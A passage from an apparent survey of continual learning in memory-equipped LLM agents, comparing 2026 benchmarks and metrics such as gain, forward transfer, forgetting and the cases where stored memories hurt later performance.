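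In June 2026, the best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history kept in the prompt, which had a gain of 25.4% and a reward of 22.3%. When the same model kept its own notes, its gain was 18.2% but its reward was only 3.5%, meaning it improved considerably on its own starting point but ended barely above GPT-5.4 without memory. ACE, a dedicated memory system that maintains a set of written lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system tested. The researchers found that agents often relied too much on recent experience and failed to reuse what they had learned earlier.

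Gain compares performance on each new question as it arrives, so it corresponds to forward transfer to the next task. It doesn't measure seen-task or all-task error, because the agent never returns to questions it has already answered. An agent could lose most of its early notes and still have a high gain if the later questions didn't require them.

Retaining everything isn't always desirable, either. Halfway through the database task, the tables get new names and some data changes format. This makes some of the agent's earlier knowledge wrong, so an agent that discards it should do better.

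*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses a related objective, the average success rate over a whole stream of tasks from several families. If the agent gets worse at one family, the average falls each time that family returns, until the agent relearns it. If the family never returns, forgetting it does not affect the average. This average therefore weights old tasks by how often they recur, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure weights them equally.

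### Related tasks and harmful memories

An agent can gain from experience only if earlier tasks contain something useful for later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds task sequences designed so that later tasks can reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or ways of working. It compares these with ordinary sequences, where such reuse isn't guaranteed, and also tests agents on held-out tasks. The tests cover coding, research and language reasoning.

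The controlled sequences showed clearer differences between memory designs in plasticity (how well the agent learned from experience). Ordinary sequences hardly distinguished the designs, so a small gain on one may mean only that there was little to reuse. On ordinary and held-out tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse, which is a failure of stability. Held-out tasks test generalization to unseen tasks, while gains within a controlled sequence show transfer to later tasks that the designers chose to be related.

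*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) arranges 100 subtasks in each of five domains by difficulty and potential for reuse, then subtracts the score for independent runs from the score for a sequential run. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) has agents carry out machine-learning experiments and separately measures how earlier work affects their starting point, exploration and final result.

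Harm from memory can be large enough to cancel its benefits. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code from several recurring families of tasks and stored instructions that had passed tests. Over 27 pairs of runs, retrieving only instructions from the same family improved average performance by 0.063 over a single shared memory, and by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was slightly worse than not learning because the agent applied instructions from one family to another, even though all the instructions were still stored.

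A complete score matrix would show such effects task by task. Researchers can produce one more easily for these agents than for models with changing weights, because they can save a copy of the memory after each task and test every copy on all the tasks, including later ones. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) applies the usual end-of-sequence measures to agents whose instructions and tools change while the model stays fixed. On four text tasks, the version designed for learning had a final average of 76.1% and forgetting of 0.40 points, while the version designed for retention had 70.7% and 0.27 points. On a second sequence with images, the retention version had both a higher final average (68.9% against 68.0%) and less forgetting (0.22 points against 0.81). Forgetting was below one point in all four cases, so on the text tasks, the gap of more than five points in final average comes almost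 entirely from how well each version first learned the tasks.
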